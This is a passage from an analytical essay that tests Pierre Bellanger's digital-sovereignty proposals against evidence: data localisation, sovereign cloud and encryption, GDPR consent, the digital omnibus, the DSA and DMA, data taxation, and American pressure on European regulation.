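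Storing data at home also has an economic cost. Matthias Bauer and colleagues at the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated in *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014) that the rules then under discussion would reduce the EU's GDP by 0.4%, or by 1.1% if storage requirements covered the whole economy. The model also included other data regulations, so its results can't be used to estimate the cost of Bellanger's plan. Some loss is more plausible than these exact figures, because if all 27 member states copied France, a small company in Lyon selling across the EU would need storage in 27 countries.

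Storing data at home can also be dangerous. Ukraine required its government to keep important data in the country until February 2022, when parliament changed the law a few days before Russia's full-scale invasion. The government then copied records to foreign clouds, out of reach of Russian missiles. Estonia keeps copies of its vital records in Luxembourg, and a treaty between the two countries leaves them under Estonian control. Bellanger favours this kind of agreement between sovereign states, but this one works because the data is stored abroad.

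### The sovereign cloud and the Health Data Hub

Senator Patrick Chaize reminded Bellanger that France had already invested heavily in a national cloud and failed. In 2012 the state agreed to put €75 million into each of two rival companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. Neither found enough customers. SFR absorbed Numergy, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020.

Bellanger called the national cloud "incantatoire", meaning that its supporters hoped to make data sovereign by repeating the word. His point about foreign equipment is mostly wrong in law. An American manufacturer that sells a server to a French company does not normally control the data on it, so it has nothing to hand over under the CLOUD Act, though it could still stop supplying parts or updates. He is right about American providers. But he did not answer Chaize's question about why customers had stayed away from the national cloud.

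The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has since set conditions that limit non-European control of cloud providers. To earn its SecNumCloud label, a provider must have its head office in the EU, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24% individually or 39% together. Non-European suppliers must have no access to customers' data. Bellanger would begin with a French system, whereas the label also accepts providers owned by other Europeans.

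The Health Data Hub, a public platform that gives researchers access to French health records, shows why the ownership of a hosting company matters. The government chose Microsoft to host the platform in 2019. The data stayed in Europe, yet in October 2020 the Conseil d'État accepted that American authorities might ask Microsoft for it. The judges let the platform continue because it was useful during the pandemic, but demanded further safeguards. The health minister promised to move the platform off Microsoft within two years, but the move took much longer. Chatelain reported in July 2026 that it had taken concrete form.

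The Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, examined the state's civilian computer systems in October 2025. It recommended that the government identify all the sensitive data that needs sovereign hosting, bring its own clouds closer together, and make the rules for hosting health data as strict as SecNumCloud's on protection from foreign laws. The 2026 inquiry found that SecNumCloud providers won almost half of the central administration's orders under the main public cloud contract in 2025, but that American companies received nearly 98% of cloud spending at the family benefits agency.

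The inquiry's 18 recommendations included an immediate moratorium on new data centres for the American cloud giants, according to Musset (2026) in *Cloud : un rapport appelle à stopper les nouveaux data centers américains*. Simply requiring data to be stored locally would have the opposite effect, since Amazon and Microsoft could comply by building more data centres in France.

Robin Berjon, a computer scientist and former vice-president at the New York Times, doubts that a country should start with hosting. He warned the inquiry, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 3* (2026), that a country starting with the cloud could get stuck there and never reach the services people use. He would start close to users, as the American companies did. Berjon works on a European social network project, so he is recommending his own approach, but the failure of Cloudwatt and Numergy lends some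 support to his warning.

### Encryption as a border

Bellanger proposes to use encryption as a territorial border for data. Under his system of sovereign encryption, data collected in France would have to follow protocols set by the national authority. A data agency, perhaps built on the CNIL, would define the standards and decide who could read which data. In his example of a museum, anyone could see the number of visitors, a smaller group could see how many fitted each profile, and only the justice ministry's services could see their names. Attached records, which he compared to bitcoins, would show how the data had been used.

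Daniel Le Métayer, a computer scientist at the round table, replied that Bellanger was confusing encryption with anonymisation. Encryption controls who can open a file, while anonymisation makes it harder to recognise a person in its contents. Anonymisation has many degrees, not just three levels. If only one visitor on a Tuesday was over 90 and came from Guéret, anyone who knows that visitor could identify them at the second level.

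The border also has a practical problem. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told Chatelain's inquiry that a cloud provider needs the key to process encrypted data, and that with the key it can also read the data. If French data goes to California without its key, an American service can store it but do little else. If the key is sent too, the border no longer protects the data. Cloud companies are developing sealed areas inside their processors that even their own staff cannot enter, but Strubel considers these neither reliable enough nor ready for general use.

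Bellanger has not said who would hold the keys in France. He was troubled that in 2016 the state could not get an encrypted messaging service shut down after a list of several dozen French people to be killed had circulated on it. His third level also assumes that the justice ministry's services can obtain names. Little would change if the museum kept its own keys and answered court orders, but an agency holding everyone's keys would become the most valuable target in the country.

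Harold Abelson and 14 other security specialists argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that giving governments access to encrypted data makes systems more complicated, and therefore easier to break, and that stored keys attract attackers. In 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to about 100 phones in Greece, including the prime minister's, by using wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's network for the police. The intruders have never been publicly identified with certainty.

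Aigrain wanted users to generate their own keys and messages to stay encrypted from sender to recipient. He noted that the NSA had spent $250 million a year corrupting encryption methods, which is a reason to distrust protocols chosen by any state. Tabaka said Google was also developing tools that would leave the key with the user. Leaving the key with the user is the better protection for private messages, but it does not help when a platform has to read the data to provide its service.

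### Trust in the state

Bellanger trusts the French state with data partly because he can vote in France. He also told Longuet that he relied on the state's schools and hospitals, and that some state always has power over a server. These are good reasons to prefer French control to American control, but weaker reasons to give the French state more data, because being able to vote does not protect that data from hackers.

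The leaks of 2026 showed this. LCP's *Cyberattaques contre l’État* (2026) reports a growing number of attacks on French public bodies since the start of the year. In August, Latombe's *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d’une commission d’enquête* (2026) called for an inquiry into leaks of data that the French had entrusted to the state. At the end of November, the Senate launched its own six-month inquiry into the state's security failures and France's digital dependence (Bador-Fritche, *Cyberattaques : le Sénat lance une commission d’enquête*, 2026). American companies suffer leaks too, but people could not switch away from a national system that everyone had to use.

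Aigrain distrusted national organisations partly because he feared deliberate surveillance. On the morning of the round table, he had heard a senior deputy on the radio calling for the state to capture and monitor data to protect the economy. In one respect, French citizens have more to fear from the French police than from the NSA, because the French police can arrest them. In October 2020, three months after Schrems II, the Court of Justice ruled that France could not routinely require telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications and movements, except during a serious threat to national security. That protection came from European law, and French citizens would keep it only if European law still took precedence over any national data agency.

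## Consent, the GDPR and stricter rules for platforms

A national data agency would take many decisions about data away from individuals, though Bellanger thinks they never really made those decisions. At the 2014 round table at the Assemblée nationale, he called users' control over their data a subterfuge that hides the wholesale siphoning of that data.

### Three objections to consent

Bellanger argued first that users cannot know what they are agreeing to. He said that someone would need a month and a half to read the terms of every digital contract that binds them, and that only an expert in consumer and internet law who was also a computer engineer could judge those terms. He gave no source, but the figure is plausible. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that Americans would each need about 200 hours a year, or five working weeks, to read the privacy policies of the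 websites they visited.

Bellanger also asked how users could check that a company had really deleted their data. Benoît Tabaka of Google France had told the round table that companies have every interest in keeping such promises, because breaking them brings bad publicity. But a broken promise brings bad publicity only if someone discovers it, which is hard even for regulators. Throughout an Irish inquiry, TikTok said that it did not store European users' data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had found some there.

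His last objection is that one person's consent exposes other people, because data about one person usually reveals something about others. If data were individual, Bellanger would accept a person's right to consent against their own interests. Shorter terms could make reading easier and regular inspections could help with checking, but neither would solve this problem.

Philippe Aigrain, the free-software advocate, added that people can consent only if they have an alternative. He said a choice of twelve search engines is useless if they all work the same way.

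### The seat belt comparison

Bellanger told the round table that the way digital services are sold is like letting drivers choose a car with or without seat belts. He said that medicines, food and even the edges of swimming pools must meet public standards, while a digital service needs only the user's consent, given with a click.

Bellanger used the seat belt comparison differently in 2019, when answering Senator Longuet. He cited seat belts along with vaccination to defend compulsory measures for the common good, on the principle that people may harm themselves but not others.

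These two versions lead to different laws. Under the 2014 version, the state could restrict companies, for example by forbidding a torch app from collecting its users' contacts. The 2019 version would also limit what citizens can do with their own data.

Seat belts are also a poor example of Bellanger's principle, because drivers who don't wear them mostly endanger themselves. French law punishes them anyway. In his debate with Bellanger, Koenig traced this way of thinking to a 1975 decision of the Conseil d'État on seat belts and helmets, and said he directly opposed it. Vaccination is a better example, because an unvaccinated person can infect others. But most data reveals little about other people, and Bellanger does not say how much harm to them would justify compulsion.

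### From welcoming the GDPR to calling it a parody

In 2018 Bellanger was pleased that the GDPR was changing things. He called it a collective bet and asked whether people would bring collective actions to make it work. A year later he told Longuet's inquiry that the regulation came from a tremendous awakening, but that it relied on consent that everyone gives distractedly several times a day. He called this "une parodie". He considered the regulation good but insufficient, because Europe makes rules without the territory, border and common rule that sovereignty needs. The inquiry's report for the Sénat was more favourable, describing the GDPR as an ambitious tool serving European values and digital sovereignty.

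Bellanger's description of the law was incomplete, because consent is only one of the six legal bases for using personal data in Article 6 of the GDPR. An organisation can also use data to carry out a contract, meet a legal obligation, protect someone's life, perform a public task, or pursue a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override. For example, a tax office does not ask for consent, and a shop can use a customer's address to deliver a parcel. The GDPR also imposes duties that apply whatever the user has agreed to, such as keeping data secure.

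He was closer to the truth about the advertising that pays for social networks. In July 2023 the Court of Justice largely ruled out the other legal bases that Meta had used for personalised advertising, which left consent. The law requires this consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, but websites often ignore these requirements. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and co-authors examined the consent banners on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimum legal requirements. In an experiment, they also found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. "Parody" is a fair description of many of these banners, though a less fair one of the law itself.

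Collective action has had some success. In January 2019 the CNIL fined Google €50 million because users setting up Android phones had not validly consented to personalised advertising. The case began with complaints from two associations, one of which, La Quadrature du Net, represented about 10,000 people.

Bellanger also asked the senators whether anyone outside Europe would recognise the GDPR's fines, which can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The answer depends on the company:

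| Company | Fine | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | €50 million (France, 2019) | Invalid consent to personalised advertising | The Conseil d'État upheld it in 2020 |
| Clearview AI | €20 million (France, 2022) | Collecting photographs of faces without a legal basis | The company did not comply, and the CNIL added €5.2 million in 2023 |
| Meta | €1.2 billion (Ireland, 2023) | Transfers of data to the United States | Meta appealed |
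| TikTok | €530 million (Ireland, 2025) | Transfers of data to China and unclear information about them | TikTok appealed |

Meta and TikTok have subsidiaries and revenue in Ireland, so Europe can collect fines from them without help from a foreign court. Bellanger's doubt was justified in the case of Clearview, an American face recognition company with no office in the EU.

Large fines do not prove that companies comply. Meta's fine equalled about twelve days of its 2023 profit. By the end of 2025 the Irish regulator had imposed about €4 billion in fines but collected only about €20 million, because companies do not have to pay until a court confirms the fine. The Meta and TikTok fines concerned data transfers, so they provide little evidence about whether users consent freely. In an article published by Annales des Mines (2022), trainee senior officials concluded that the GDPR had not changed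 the situation after three years. Like Bellanger, they wanted to give the GDPR a collective dimension.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission promised that the package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

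The Commission wanted people to be able to refuse cookies with a single click, or to record their choice once in the browser, which would pass it on to every website. The second idea is in a proposed Article 88b. *Take Action!*, by Kill the Cookie Banner!, urges members of the European Parliament to support it. The browser setting would spare people a lot of clicking, but it would not resolve Bellanger's objection about other people, because each person would still consent alone.

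The Commission also proposed that data should count as personal only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person. If a hospital replaced its patients' names with codes and sent the records to a laboratory that had no means of identifying the patients, the records would still be personal data for the hospital but not for the laboratory. The laboratory could then use them without following the GDPR.

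National governments rejected that change in the position they agreed, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) dates to 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition and added standards for coded data. The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that they were backing away from simplification. Rudl (2026) made the opposite complaint in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, that they would open personal data to AI training.

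Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which noyb, the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, analysed in its *Ranking* (2026). The governments and Parliament still have to agree on a text, so as of early December 2026 the GDPR's definition of personal data and its rules on consent remain unchanged.

### His proposals for platforms

Since Bellanger set out his proposals, the EU has passed two major laws on platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers content and the risks it creates, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest companies can use their control over app stores, operating systems and other services. Parts of both laws resemble what he wanted, but they developed separately, out of European consumer and competition policy.

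In his 2014 book, Bellanger called for a public body to develop a French operating system. By 2019 he was willing to accept American and Chinese phones if their makers built French rules into the software. He compared this to the European label on a Chinese toy that an American shop sells in France. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply a similar idea to software security from December 2027, using the CE mark found on toys. The DMA already requires Apple and Google to let people choose their default browser and install other app stores. Neither law lets France set encryption protocols or decide who can read the data.

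Bellanger told the senators that foreign companies had accepted such rules in every other country that had asked. This is wrong. Google moved its Chinese search engine out of mainland China in 2010 because it no longer wanted to censor results, and Meta blocked news in Canada in 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law.

Bellanger finds it unacceptable that an investigating judge cannot examine an algorithm because it is abroad. At the 2014 round table, the computer scientist Daniel Le Métayer asked Google to let an independent body such as the CNIL audit its ranking of search results. Tabaka replied that American and European competition authorities had already seen a lot of information. Le Métayer said a single inspection was not enough because the algorithm kept changing.

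The DSA now requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can also demand explanations of their algorithms. These powers belong mainly to regulators rather than French judges. In July 2025 X, Elon Musk's social network, refused to give its recommendation algorithm to Paris prosecutors, who suspected that someone had manipulated it. The prosecutors searched X's Paris offices the following February. X denied any wrongdoing, but its refusal shows that the problem Bellanger described still exists.

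Bellanger would ban people from giving an app access to their address book unless the app had special authorisation to ask for it. As Tabaka pointed out, apps on phones already need the user's permission. The user's friends, however, have no say. Under the GDPR, the company needs its own legal basis for using the friends' data, although nobody checks this in advance.

His proposal would bring back something like the French system before 2018, when organisations had to declare many uses of data to the CNIL or obtain its authorisation. This would protect friends better than a pop-up message. But app stores offer well over a million apps, and waiting for approval would be harder for a small developer than for WhatsApp.

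Bellanger believes that everyone has a right to a standard version of the online world that does not adapt to their preferences ("neutralité du monde"). He said that a shopping site may charge more to someone with a new Mac than to someone with an old PC, and that children researching the Dreyfus affair got different search results depending on their parents' politics. Tabaka answered that Google had for four or five years offered a button for non-personalised results.

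The DSA comes very close to this proposal. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen another, and Meta appealed. The DSA does not cover prices, and European consumer law allows personalised prices as long as the seller discloses that they are personalised.

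Bellanger calls user control a subterfuge, so it is odd that he asks here for an option that users would have to choose themselves. A standard version would not be neutral either, because a search engine has to put some result first.

### The "dataxe"

Bellanger told the senators that tax should be based on data, a proposal he called the "dataxe". Companies would pay it where they collect the data. People in France were already discussing a tax on data collection before his book appeared. Two senior officials, Nicolas Colin and Pierre Collin, had proposed a tax that would encourage companies to treat data well, and the Conseil national du numérique's *Compte rendu de la 2ème session* (2013) records a debate about it among some 60 participants.

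France introduced a digital services tax two months after Bellanger testified. It applies to companies that earn at least €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France from targeted advertising or from online marketplaces and similar services. The 2019 law set the rate at 3% of French revenue, calculated by multiplying total revenue from these services by the share of users in France. If a company earned €1 billion from targeted advertising and 5% of the users concerned were in France, it would owe 3% of €50 million, or €1.5 million.

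Like the dataxe, this tax is based on the user's location rather than the server's. Companies may host data far from where they collect or use it, which the think tank Institut Sapiens (2019) saw as a problem with the bill. This tax avoids that problem, but it falls on revenue, not data. A dataxe would need a way to measure data, and Bellanger has not said whether a photograph should count for as much as a year of location records. Koenig would avoid having to measure data by letting people sell theirs and charging VAT on the sales.

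### Innovation

At the 2014 round table, Bellanger said the internet industry resisted his proposals in the name of innovation and the free flow of data. He translated "innovation" as the ability to use people's data without their control, and "flow" as pillage.

There is evidence for the industry's objection. Rebecca Janssen and co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated in 2022 that the GDPR had driven out about a third of them and halved the launch of new ones. Garrett Johnson and co-authors found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% just after the GDPR took effect, and that Google's share of what remained grew. Large firms can afford more lawyers, so strict rules can strengthen the companies that Bellanger most wants to restrain.

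Robin Berjon, the computer scientist who warned the 2026 inquiry against starting with the cloud, defends regulation on economic grounds in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*. Berjon argues that businesses invest where rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. GDPR enforcement has often been unpredictable, so the law's record does not settle how a better-enforced law would affect innovation.

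### Why he did not expect break-ups

Longuet reminded Bellanger that the United States had used competition law to break up Standard Oil and the telephone company AT&T, and asked whether the same could happen to the internet giants. Bellanger did not think so, citing his comparison with the East India companies. England claimed to guarantee the freedom of the seas because it controlled them, he said, and the United States does the same with the network.

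Bernard Benhamou, head of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique, gave a more technical reason in an interview with Dardayrol and Mantienne (2019), in *Concurrence et numérique*. Competition regulators usually look for higher prices as evidence of harm, but prices are a poor guide when the service is free.

Bellanger's prediction has held up better than his explanation. In September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly refused the American government's request to make it sell the Chrome browser. In November another judge rejected the government's case for separating Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta. The government's attempts to break up these companies are hard to explain if it was protecting them. The East India Company is also an awkward precedent, since the British government took away its powers in 1858.

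### European law and American pressure

The American government has defended its companies much more firmly against Europe. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries that taxed or regulated those companies. That December the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The United States then banned Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the American government had told its diplomats to lobby against foreign data sovereignty laws.

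If Bellanger is right that law without power is only a parody, Europe would have given way to Washington. Europe has not repealed its laws, and the Commission opened another investigation into X in January 2026. But the Commission may have become more cautious. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million under the DMA, about 0.1% of the company's annual revenue, when the maximum was 10%. Fear of Washington could explain the small fine, but so could the length of the breach, which was less than a year. The digital omnibus does not prove that Europe yielded either, since European businesses had themselves been asking for simpler rules.

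The main argument against Bellanger's view is what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell to Europe's large, wealthy market has to follow its rules, and often applies them elsewhere because running two systems costs more. Europe does not need to own the technology for this to work. It brought in about 23% of Meta's revenue in 2024, so leaving would cost Meta far more than any fine it has paid there. Atlantico's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026) warns, however, that Europe could end up setting standards while others supply the world's technology. The size of its market also would not give Europe a replacement if an American president ordered companies to cut off a service there.

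Size also matters for Bellanger's plan to begin with France. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. France kept its tax when the United States threatened tariffs on champagne in 2019, although it delayed collection for most of 2020. But France had the support of the EU, which negotiates trade for all its members and had promised a joint response.
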